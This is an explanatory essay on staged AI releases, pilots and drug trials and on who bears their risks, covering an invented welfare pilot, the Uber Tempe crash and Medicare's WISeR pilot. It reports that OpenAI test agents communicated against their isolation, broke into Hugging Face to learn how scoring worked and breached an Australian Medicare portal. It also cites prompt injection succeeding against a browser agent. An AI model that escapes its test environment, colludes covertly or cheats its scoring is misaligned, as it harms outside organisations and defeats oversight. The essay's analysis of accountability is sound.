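# Who absorbs the risk in staged AI deployments and pilot programs

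## How staged releases work and the argument against them

A staged release gives a new product, drug or public service to a small group first and widens access only if the results are acceptable. Software companies ship updates this way, governments try policies in a few towns, and drug developers give a compound to a few dozen people before giving it to thousands. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the practice because tests before release catch only part of what goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that test conditions "will never perfectly match" real use, so the company wants to supplement its tests with limited, monitored deployment that it can pause or roll back.

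### Staged rollouts, canaries, pilots and betas

In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to a small share of users and raises the share step by step if all goes well. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* explains how this works for Android apps. The developer sets a percentage, the app store picks that share of users at random without telling them, and the percentage stays the same until the developer raises it. If a fault turns up, the developer can halt the rollout, which protects everyone who has not yet received the update. Those who already have it stay on the faulty version until a repaired one arrives. If the developer starts a second update before finishing the first, the same users receive that one first too.

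A canary release sends a small slice of live traffic to a new version of a service, often for a very short time. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses the term for both putting a change live in part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how it does there. Engineers compare the new version (the canary) with the old one (the control), which handles the rest of the traffic. If the new version fails on 20% of requests, releasing it to 5% of traffic spoils 1% of all requests instead of 20%. Within that 5%, however, one request in five still fails. The name comes from coal mining, where gas overcame canaries before miners because the birds are smaller and breathe faster.

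A pilot is a time-limited live use of a system on real cases, meant to inform a decision about wider use. It often covers one place, such as a town or an office, whereas a rollout would cover a percentage of users. *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003), a review of British government pilots, calls a policy pilot a "test run" and separates impact pilots, which measure whether a policy works, from process pilots, which explore how best to deliver it. Many pilots try to do both. For AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) puts the pilot after simulations and tests in an isolated copy of the real environment, and before full deployment.

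A beta program gives people, usually volunteers, early access to an unfinished product. *How the beta phase works*, the UK government's guide for its own digital services, divides the stage into a private beta for a limited number of invited people and a public beta for anyone who needs the service. Teams following the guide also keep any older service running until the new one is fully live, so there should be a service to go back to.

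The people who go first in beta tests, staged rollouts and pilots differ mainly in what they know and whether they can opt out. Beta testers generally know that the product is unfinished and can stop using it. App users in a staged rollout don't know they are in one, though they are chosen at random and the stakes are often low. People in a pilot may know about it and still have no choice, for example when it handles their benefit claim and they can't apply anywhere else.

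Every form of staged release has a gate, a rule or meeting that determines from the results whether the rollout expands, pauses or stops. In a canary release the gate can be automatic, with the system rolling back the change if the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's. In government the gate tends to be a formal assessment or a board meeting, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. *Test and Learn* (Voisey, Crabolu and colleagues, 2026), an annex to the British government's handbook on evaluation, advises teams to agree in advance what evidence would justify continuing, adapting or stopping. Otherwise the time and effort already spent become a reason to continue.

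### An invented case: the benefits assistant

Suppose a welfare agency pays housing support to 200,000 people and wants an AI assistant to help with their claims. The assistant reads payslips and rent contracts, works out what the agency owes each claimant and drafts a decision, which a caseworker checks and sends. The assistant did well when the company that built it ran it on old, closed cases, but nobody knows how it will do on live ones.

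The agency decides to try the new tool on 1,000 claimants. A random draw across the country would mean training staff in forty offices, so the agency picks one office with a keen manager and takes the next 1,000 people who apply or renew there. Each gets a letter about the tool, with a phone number for complaints. The letter doesn't offer the option of having the claim handled as before, because the office has switched to the tool.

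Before the pilot starts, the agency writes down its gate for the next stage. After twelve weeks, a board will count the claimants with a confirmed error in the pilot's records. If there are fewer than 20, the agency will extend the assistant to 20,000 people. If there are 20 to 50, it will pause for repairs, and if there are more than 50, it will stop. An error enters the records when a caseworker notices it, or when a claimant complains and the agency agrees.

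In week three, the assistant mistakes a man's fortnightly wage for a weekly one, which doubles his recorded income and cuts his payment. He phones, a caseworker corrects the sum, and the error goes into the log. In week five, the assistant makes the same mistake with a woman's wage. She assumes the rules have changed and borrows from her sister to pay the rent. Because she doesn't phone, the error isn't logged.

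By week twelve the log holds 12 confirmed errors, which is below the limit of 20, so the board approves the expansion. Everyone has followed the rules, but the board still does not know how many people the assistant harmed. The number of logged errors depends on both the harm rate, which is the share of people in the group who are harmed, and the reporting rate, which is the share of harmed people whose harm is recorded. A low number can therefore mean either that few people were harmed or that few of the harms were reported.

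The log also doesn't show how many mistakes the caseworkers made before they had the assistant. For similar reasons, Google recommends running the old and new versions side by side. It warns against comparing before with after because so much else changes over time.

### How drug testing compares

Drug developers test in similar stages. Phase I is the first safety testing in people, often on paid, healthy volunteers. US regulations, in the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, describe it as the "initial introduction of an investigational new drug into humans". *Step 3*, a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives typical figures for each phase. Phase I takes 20 to 100 people and several months. Phase II takes up to several hundred patients and looks at efficacy and side effects, and Phase III takes 300 to 3,000 over one to four years. Phase IV follows several thousand more after approval.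 About 70% of drugs get past Phase I, about 33% past Phase II and 25 to 30% past Phase III.

The benefits pilot is about the size of a Phase III trial, but it is closer to Phase I in how little anyone knows beforehand about live use. The FDA notes that the smaller phases can miss less common side effects, and a pilot can miss rare errors for the same reason. An error that affects one claimant in 2,000 would more likely than not go undetected in a pilot of 1,000, even if everyone affected complained.

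The bigger difference is in how the two look for harm. Phase I staff typically keep volunteers in a research facility, control their diet and draw blood repeatedly. Trial investigators record each adverse event, meaning any unwanted medical occurrence in a participant, whether or not the drug caused it. The benefits agency mostly waits for people to call and report problems.

Early users bear the risk of a staged release and are also the source of information about that risk. *Advancing Ethics and Policy for Healthy‐Volunteer Research through a Model‐Organism Framework* (Fisher and Walker, 2019) describes both roles in Phase I trials, where volunteers accept some danger with no direct medical benefit and their bodies stand in for those of future patients. The 1,000 claimants are in much the same position, except that they aren't paid. The woman who borrowed from her sister was harmed, but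 the agency never received the information that was supposed to justify exposing her to that harm.

### The argument

Objections to trying out technology on people with little power have often been objections about justice. *Decolonial AI* (2020), for example, criticises organisations that test predictive systems in foreign countries because the safeguards there are weak. (The paper calls this "beta-testing", and uses the term for people who never volunteered as well as for those who did.) A second argument starts from a similar observation and arrives at a claim about evidence, which ought to worry even a developer who cares nothing for fairness. It has four premises:

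1. Organisations often choose first users because they are easy to reach and cannot refuse.
2. Such people report fewer of the harms they suffer, or nobody asks them.
3. The system harms them in different ways, or at a different rate, from later users.
4. Those who decide on expansion rely on the uncorrected record.

The conclusion is that the system looks safer than it is, so that a rollout may widen when it should have paused.

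A captive user is someone, like the housing claimants, who cannot refuse or leave a pilot without losing something they need. Convenience selection means choosing the first group because it is easy or cheap to reach, when the question under study does not require that group. The benefits agency selected for convenience and ended up with captive users. But an invented case proves nothing about real pilots, and each premise is a claim about how organisations and people behave that could be false.

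The argument depends more on some premises than on others. Missing reports and a trusting board are enough to make a system look safer than it was for the people in the pilot. The claim about selection explains why the problem should be worse in pilots than elsewhere, and the claim that first users differ determines whether the result carries over to the next 20,000. Evidence that captive users report as fully as anyone else would therefore weaken the argument far more than evidence that most organisations choose their first users well, which would leave its core intact.

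### What would refute each premise

*Canary Release* (2014), a short guide of a kind widely used by software engineers, lists several ways to choose the first users: a random sample, the company's own employees, or people with a particular profile. Google picks app users at random. Premise 1 is wrong about releases like these, although app users who don't know about the selection cannot refuse it. Because the premise says "often", a few shocking or careful pilots cannot settle whether it is true. Refuting it would take a count across many releases, probably sector by sector, showing that captive groups were rare or that the research question required them. The motive for choosing a group matters less than it might seem. The benefits agency picked its office because the manager was keen, without considering the claimants' weak position, but the claimants were just as captive.

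To find out whether captive users report less, an investigator needs a second measure of harm that does not depend on users reporting it. An auditor could recheck all 1,000 files, or a researcher could phone every claimant, and then count how many of the harms had reached the log. The investigator would then repeat the check with people who were free to leave and compare the two groups. If the same share of harms reached the records in both, premise 2 would be false, though a log built on complaints might still miss many harms. That result is plausible, because someone who lives on a payment has a strong reason to chase the missing part of it, while a customer with other options may leave without complaining.

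Some harms are recorded without anyone having to report them. For a simple web service, Google recommends monitoring error codes and response times, which servers log automatically. When the harm is a crash, nearly every case may be recorded. But a wrong benefit decision that arrives promptly counts as a success on both measures.

Premise 3 doesn't say whether first users suffer more or less harm than later ones. People without savings probably suffer more from a short payment than later users who have them. A pilot on them would then overstate the danger to everyone else, and that error would offset some of the missing reports. The argument works only if first users suffer less harm than later ones, or not enough more to make up for the missing reports. First users might have simpler cases, for instance, or closer supervision, which Reid and colleagues warn can mask problems in a pilot.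 If the rate of the same kinds of harm, measured in the same way, stayed about the same after expansion, that would be evidence against the premise. Choosing first users at random makes a large difference unlikely, so in practice this premise depends heavily on the one about selection. Fisher and Walker raise a related doubt about drug testing, where safety data from a small pool of healthy, mostly male volunteers may not apply to patients.

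The claim about decision-makers can fail in two ways. First, a board might correct the record before relying on it. Voisey and colleagues recommend combining figures with interviews and observation, and looking early for unplanned negative effects. If the benefits board had audited a sample of files and adjusted its count of 12 accordingly, premise 4 would not apply to it. Second, the board might not rely on the record at all. Jowell found that some British pilots never had a real chance of influencing the policy in time. In such a case, a biased safety record misleads no one because ministers have already decided, and the fault lies in running a pilot that could not change anything. Comparing the minutes of gate meetings with the criteria the agency set beforehand would usually show which of these had happened.

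## Who can be harmed in a pilot, and who pays

The log in the invented benefits pilot can record only one kind of harm, a wrong decision on a claimant's payment. The pilot can also harm other people, including some who have never heard of the assistant. A board that counts only claimants will miss them, even if claimants complain readily. Judging a pilot's safety record therefore requires a list of everyone the pilot could have hurt.

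A person bears a risk from a pilot if it might leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The size of the risk depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The person harmed may not be the one who ends up paying, because someone else can compensate them afterwards. Suppose the wage mistake cuts the woman's housing payment by £150 a month for four months. She bore the risk, and at first she covers the £600 with her sister's help. If the agency later finds the mistake and pays the arrears, taxpayers cover the £600 instead. The arrears don't make up for four months of worry, or for any late fee her landlord charged.

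The cost can move only if somebody notices the harm. Until then, the woman is £600 short.

### The people at risk

The operator is the person who works the system, such as a caseworker who checks an AI assistant's drafts. Operators are easy to overlook because they belong to the organisation running the pilot. Some face physical danger, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car. More often they risk blame, since the caseworker's name is on the decision even when the assistant did the calculations.

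A user works with the system for their own purposes, like someone beta testing a photo app that deletes a year of their pictures. The person affected is the one whose case, body or money the system acts on. Users know which product they were using when things went wrong, but the person affected may not know which product was involved. The housing claimants and Phase I volunteers are people affected, although the volunteers know they are in a trial. One person can have two of these roles. A patient who types symptoms into a prescribing chatbot is both its user and the person affected.

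Bystanders have no role in the pilot. A pedestrian near a test car is a bystander, and so is a landlord who gets the rent late because the assistant underpaid a claimant. An agency could phone all 1,000 claimants to ask how they fared, but it has no list of bystanders.

People in the comparison group go without the system so that researchers can see what difference it makes, and they lose out if it turns out to be good. In 1986 researchers stopped an American trial of the HIV drug zidovudine (AZT) early because 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, against 1 of the 145 on the drug. Few comparison groups fare nearly as badly. Claimants at the agency's other 39 offices keep the service they had, and they are better off without the assistant if it makes more mistakes than the caseworkers did.

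### Harm to people who had joined no pilot

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Herzberg was neither Uber's customer nor its employee. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she was looking at her phone.

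The Board gave Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight. Only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of her death.

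The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they only partly control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because her job was to watch the road and she wasn't doing it. But Uber had cut its test-car crews from two people to one a few months earlier, so nobody else was in the car to notice.

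Uber knew that its cars shared the road with strangers, but in July 2026 an AI evaluation harmed a company that was supposed to have no contact with it. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks in a supposedly isolated environment when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

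An unintended flaw in the test made the task impossible for many of these agents, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, and less to steal the answers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". A small fraction of the activity was also missing from their data. The totals are therefore estimates, though the scale isn't in much doubt.

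Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the damage from the other side. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that it hosts for the public, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. It also had a good deal of work to do:

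- Staff responded around the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials.
- The company brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police.
- When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so they had to run an openly available model on their own machines.

Some of the work fell to the platform's users, who were bystanders just as Hugging Face was. The company advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. When Hugging Face gave this advice, it didn't know which AI model was behind the attack. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

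An OpenAI agent had already broken into a government website in Australia a month earlier, and there it took far longer for the news to reach the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The news then travelled slowly:

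| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record by this date, after a retrospective review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
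| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor. He also called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agency's staff did the checks and repairs, some of them overnight, and the government later set up a taskforce and ordered a review, so Australian taxpayers paid for much of the clean-up.

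In all three cases, people outside the first group were also exposed. A canary release that sends 5% of traffic to a new version limits the damage to 5% of requests only if the harm stays within those requests. A test car can hit anyone on its route, and an agent that can get onto the internet can reach computers anywhere. Keeping the number of users small does little to protect bystanders from such systems. Bystanders depend on barriers such as an attentive driver or an isolated test environment, and in these cases the barriers failed.

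The cases give mixed evidence on whether harm to bystanders goes unrecorded. Herzberg's death could hardly have gone unnoticed. Hugging Face had a security team and automatic detection, found the intrusion within days and published an account before it knew who was responsible. The Medicare breach is much stronger evidence that harm can go unrecorded, since the agency began its checks only after OpenAI wrote to it, and OpenAI had found the incident by reviewing billions of past runs. Any list of known cases leaves out incidents that neither side noticed, so these three can't show how common such incidents are.

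### What California and Australia want to change

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), says that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta called the incident "entirely foreseeable" and is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices.

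The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for a danger or interference that affects the community at large. That claim suits harm to bystanders because it doesn't require victims to have bought or used anything. Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. He is also seeking civil penalties, but those go to public funds, so a win for the state would not in itself pay Hugging Face back for its staff's time.

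OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. If other labs have the same problem, that is a reason for rules covering all of them, but it doesn't settle who should pay for this break-in. The court has not yet ruled on any of the allegations.

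Australia is planning new laws, and in November its government announced an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". A government-commissioned review after the breach also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. Information Age notes that Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. A duty to report quickly would help even where the harm is small, since an agency can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about.

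### How often drug trials injure volunteers

Nobody can calculate a harm rate from three incidents without knowing how many people and organisations the tests exposed, and nobody knows that number. Phase I drug trials do allow the calculation, because their staff know exactly who took part and record what happens to each person. In a meta-analysis for *The BMJ*, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues examined 394 Phase I trials that Pfizer ran between 2004 and 2011. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, there were 34 serious adverse events among 11,028 healthy, paid participants, or 0.31%, and no participant died or suffered lasting disability because of an experimental drug.

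A "serious" event here is one that causes death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or leads to a disability or birth defect. The investigators linked 11 of the 34 events to the drug and 7 to study procedures. The other 16 were unrelated to either, including four in people on placebo. Taking part therefore caused 18 serious events, about one for every 610 participations. According to Penn Today, more than 100,000 healthy people enter such trials worldwide each year. If the same rate held everywhere, that would mean at least 160 or so serious injuries a year.

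Nearly 64% of participants had at least one adverse event, most often a headache or drowsiness. The investigators rated 85% of the events as mild and judged about a quarter of the events unrelated to the drug. A complaint-based log like the benefits agency's would probably miss most of these events.

The data are too limited to support Emanuel's argument that the findings leave claims of high risk in Phase I "essentially without empirical validity". They come from one company's three dedicated testing sites and include no cancer trials. The 11,028 participations also came from only 4,620 people. If each serious event happened to a different person, 0.74% of the individuals had one, more than twice the headline rate. People who reacted badly to one trial may have been less likely to sign up for another, which would make the pool look less prone to bad reactions than newcomers are.

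The study also can't rule out rare disasters. Even with no deaths in 11,028 participations, the true death rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,700 (the usual 95% upper limit, which is three divided by the number of participations). Such disasters do happen. In London in 2006, a new antibody caused organ failure in all six volunteers who received it, and a trial in Rennes, France, killed one man in 2016 and put several others in hospital. The study supports the narrower claim that an experienced company with close medical supervision can keep serious injuries to a few per thousand participations. It provides little evidence about the risk in a pilot without that supervision.

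### Who pays for injuries in trials

No general US federal law requires drug companies to compensate people injured in their trials. For research that involves more than minimal risk, federal rules require the consent form to explain whether compensation and medical treatment are available, but a company can comply by stating that it offers neither. It may not ask volunteers to sign away their right to sue for negligence. However, a volunteer who sues normally has to prove that somebody was at fault, and a drug can injure people even when everyone has followed the protocol. If nobody was at fault and the company has offered nothing, the volunteer or their health insurer pays for treatment. A presidential commission on bioethics concluded in 2011 that injured participants should not have to pay for their own care.

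India requires compensation. Under its clinical trial rules of 2019, the company or institution behind a trial must provide free medical care to an injured participant for as long as necessary, or until it turns out that the trial did not cause the injury. If the trial did cause it, compensation is due as well, and the drug regulator sets the amount. For a death the formula is:

compensation = 800,000 rupees × F × R ÷ 99.37

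F is an age factor that falls from 228.54 for the youngest participants to 99.37 for those aged 65 or over. R depends on how ill the participant was beforehand and ranges from 0.5 for the terminally ill to 4 for healthy volunteers. The family of a healthy 65-year-old would therefore receive 3.2 million rupees.

The Indian rules also cover some people whom a count of drug reactions would leave out. A participant on placebo can claim if the trial withheld available standard treatment, which protects part of the comparison group. A child injured in the womb because a parent took part can also claim, even though the child is a bystander. Guaranteed treatment gives injured people a reason to come forward. The company has the opposite incentive because each injury it accepts responsibility for costs it money, which is a good reason to have a regulator decide.

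### Who pays for injuries in AI sandboxes

To encourage AI testing, governments have set up regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system on agreed terms under an authority's supervision. Companies often hope for some relief from the usual rules. The people at risk have much more to lose if that relief covers claims by those who get hurt as well as fines owed to the state.

The European Union's AI Act treats liability for damage separately from fines. Under Article 57, as adopted in 2024, companies in a regulatory sandbox remain liable under EU and national law for any damage their experiments cause to third parties. But the authorities will not fine a company for breaching the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Companies are also liable for damage when they test in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, where separate rules on consent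 apply.

A company that is liable for harm may still never pay for it. Article 57 creates no compensation fund and doesn't make a claim any easier to prove, so an injured person still depends on ordinary liability law. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped such claimants, in some cases by letting courts presume that a company's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, but abandoned it in 2025. A claimant who has lost £600, or the equivalent in euros, is unlikely to hire an expert to find out how an AI model misread a payslip.

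Under a 2024 law, companies in Utah's sandbox sign individual "regulatory mitigation agreements" with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An agreement can reduce civil fines, give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty applies, and specify when the company must pay restitution to users. The agreement must also limit the test, for example by the number and type of users or by area, and list the safeguards. The company has to show that it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test. All legal requirements still apply unless the agreement expressly waives or modifies them, and Utah cannot waive federal law.

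The protection a Utah agreement offers therefore depends on its wording, and two companies in the same sandbox may owe their users different things. The law mentions restitution only for users. Someone hurt by a system they never used would have to bring an ordinary claim against the company or settle with it, as Herzberg's family did with Uber.

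## Who is chosen to go first

According to premise 1, organisations often choose first users who are easy to reach and cannot refuse. Those two features don't always go together. A company that tries a product on its own subscribers has chosen people who are easy to reach but can refuse. A government can choose the first region for a new policy with great care and still give nobody there a way to opt out.

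### A test from medical ethics

The best-known test of how researchers choose their subjects comes from the *Belmont Report*, which a US national commission issued in 1979 after abuses in medical research became public. The commission wanted reviewers to ask whether researchers were picking some groups for "their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability" when the problem under study gave no reason to choose them. Its examples were welfare patients, racial and ethnic minorities, and people confined to institutions.

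The Tuskegee study fails the test badly. Researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men, although the disease affects all kinds of people and studying it did not require subjects from that group. They withheld effective treatment from the men to avoid interrupting the project.

The benefits pilot partly passes this test. The agency wants to know whether its assistant works on housing claims, and it can only learn that from people who claim housing support, so choosing welfare recipients is fine. But the choice of office fails the test, because the agency's question was about forty offices and it picked the one with the least resistance.

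The commission was writing about biomedical and behavioural research, and it expressly declined to set policy for social experiments. Applying its test to a pilot in a public service is an analogy. It is still a useful one, because it separates convenience selection from three other ways of filling a first group:

- **Random selection**, as in an app store's staged rollout, spreads the risk evenly but gives nobody a choice.
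- **Self-selection** leaves people to come forward. Whoever sets the price, the pay and the hours still has a large say in who does.
- **Selection by need** starts with the people whom existing services fail. From the outside it can look exactly like convenience selection, since people with poor services often have nowhere else to go.

### Who takes part in Phase I trials

People volunteer for phase I drug trials for money and can withdraw, but in the United States those who sign up are disproportionately poor, male and Black. *Healthy volunteers in US phase I clinical trials* (Kalbaugh, Kalbaugh and colleagues, 2021) followed 178 volunteers, recruited at seven clinics in 2013, for three years. Two-thirds belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. About 41% were Black, around three times the share in the US population. Only a quarter had full-time jobs, and about a third treated trials as their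 full-time work.

Volunteers in Sweden look rather different. Rein-Hedin, Schultzberg and colleagues surveyed 135 people at two research units in Uppsala for *Characteristics, Motivations, and Preferences of Healthy Volunteers in Phase I Clinical Trials* (2025).

| | US volunteers, 2013 | Swedish volunteers, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 74% | 56% |
| Without work | 41% (including retired people) | 9% (job seekers only) |
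| Low income | 46% had a household income under $25,000 a year | 58% earned under 20,000 kronor a month (national median for employees: 35,600) |
| In their first trial | 21% | 51% |
| Had joined five or more trials | 51% | 13% |

Volunteers in both Sweden and the United States had low incomes, but more than a third of the Swedish volunteers were students, and the Swedish group was about as satisfied with its finances as the general population. Its unemployment rate was close to the national rate. Only 11% of the Swedish volunteers were born abroad, compared with 21% of the population. The Swedish study did not record race, which the country's ethics rules treat as sensitive, so it is unknown whether the American racial pattern also holds in Sweden.

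Money probably explains part of the difference. American trials pay $100 to $300 a day, according to Fisher and Walker, and spending days or weeks in the clinic is hard to combine with a steady job. Sweden taxes trial pay as income, and any part-time income reduces unemployment benefits. An unemployed Swede on benefits therefore has less to gain from a trial than an unemployed American with no other income.

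The gap in repeat participation may be smaller than it looks. Someone who joins six trials a year is six times as likely to be in a clinic on recruitment day as someone who joins one, so the American figures overstate how common frequent volunteers are among everyone who has ever taken part. They better reflect who is carrying the risk on any given day. The Swedish survey lasted nearly three years and counted each person once, so it is less distorted in this way. It also missed people who dropped out and never returned, and a single company ran both units.

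The link between poverty and repeat participation is weaker than Kalbaugh and colleagues suggest. Their summary lists people with household incomes under $25,000 among the groups that joined the most trials over the longest time. But when the study began, those people had completed a median of 3 trials, compared with 7 for people with household incomes of $25,000 to $50,000. Only in the following three years did the poorer group join more trials, 4 compared with 3. Perhaps frequent volunteers earn enough from trials to leave the lowest bracket. The racial difference is more consistent. Black volunteers had completed twice as many trials as non-Hispanic white volunteers when the study began, and they joined twice as many afterwards.

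The same groups are often underrepresented in later trials, which test drugs on patients who might benefit from them. Fisher and Walker add that Phase I volunteers frequently lack health insurance, so they may never get the drugs they helped to test. Safety trials of new drugs may require healthy volunteers, but there is no scientific reason for those volunteers to be poor. Recruiters don't have to seek out poor people, because an offer of a few thousand dollars for two weeks' confinement attracts people who have the time and need the money. American clinics can fill their beds this way. These volunteers are easily available in the Belmont sense, even though they selected themselves.

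### How five AI releases chose their first users

AI developers and agencies have used several selection rules since 2024, and they differ enormously in how many people they expose.

| Release | Start | First group | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeAI, which leads medical visits | 2024 | Cardiology patients in Southern California | Patients of the company's own clinics |
| OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent | January 2025 | US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro | Paying customers |
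| Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser agent | August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | Paying customers from a waiting list |
| WISeR, AI-assisted approval of Medicare treatments | January 2026 | Six states with 6.4 million beneficiaries | Everyone in states chosen for comparison |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 50 organisations | Picked by the developer for security work |

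OpenAI offered Operator first to subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan, which cost $200 a month. Operator could fill in forms and place orders on websites, so a mistake might cost the user money. Anthropic started smaller with Claude for Chrome, and asked for testers whose computers held nothing safety-critical or especially sensitive. Web pages and emails can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent, and in Anthropic's own tests such attacks still succeeded 11.2% of the time with the safeguards on.

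Premise 1 is wrong about both releases. These subscribers were easy to reach, since the companies already had their email addresses and card details, but they weren't in a compromised position. They could ignore the new agent and keep the rest of what they were paying for, and a high price keeps out most people who couldn't afford a loss. Anthropic's request went further by steering the risk towards those with less to lose.

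Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers did. The group consisted largely of technology companies and others that maintain such software, so its members were chosen for a reason directly related to the purpose of the release. A company with its own security department can also turn down an offer from Anthropic.

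### Medicare's pilot in six states

Medicare is the US federal health insurance program for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. In traditional Medicare, doctors have mostly treated patients first and billed afterwards. Private insurers more often require prior authorization, so the doctor has to ask the insurer for approval before treating the patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing prior authorization in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS plans to run the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, until the end of 2031.

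WISeR covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and some knee surgeries. Technology companies review requests for these services with the help of AI and earn a share of the money Medicare saves. A human clinician has to review every refusal.

Few patients will need one of these services in a given year. In Washington, about 18,600 of the more than 780,000 people in traditional Medicare used them in 2024. If the other states are similar, WISeR affects the treatment of roughly 150,000 people a year.

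CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the six pilot states were chosen for how feasible a comparison would be, how many of the model's services doctors there provide, and geographic diversity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025), each pilot state shares a claims-processing region with states outside the pilot, so evaluators can compare neighbouring states whose claims go through the same contractor. CMS therefore had a reason tied to the question under study, rather than to ease, and on this point WISeR does better than the hypothetical benefits agency.

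Other Americans faced such reviews before patients in traditional Medicare did. Nearly everyone in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, already has a plan that requires prior authorization for some services, and many of those plans use similar technology.

Neither patients nor doctors in the six states can opt out. A doctor may treat a patient without requesting prior authorization, but a reviewer will then examine the claim before Medicare pays, and the doctor may get nothing. The doctor, not the patient, decides whether to skip the request. Patients can appeal a denied claim, and they may be able to switch to Medicare Advantage, but its plans use prior authorization far more often. In 2023 they made 1.8 prior authorization decisions per member, compared with 0.01 in traditional Medicare.

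Some patients learned of the pilot only when they arrived for treatment. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. In February the clinic told him he now needed approval first. He went home and returned about a month later for the injection, driving ten hours in total.

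### What WISeR's first months show

WISeR's contractors were not ready. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software worked. A high approval rate in Ohio during that time would not have measured how well the AI judged requests.

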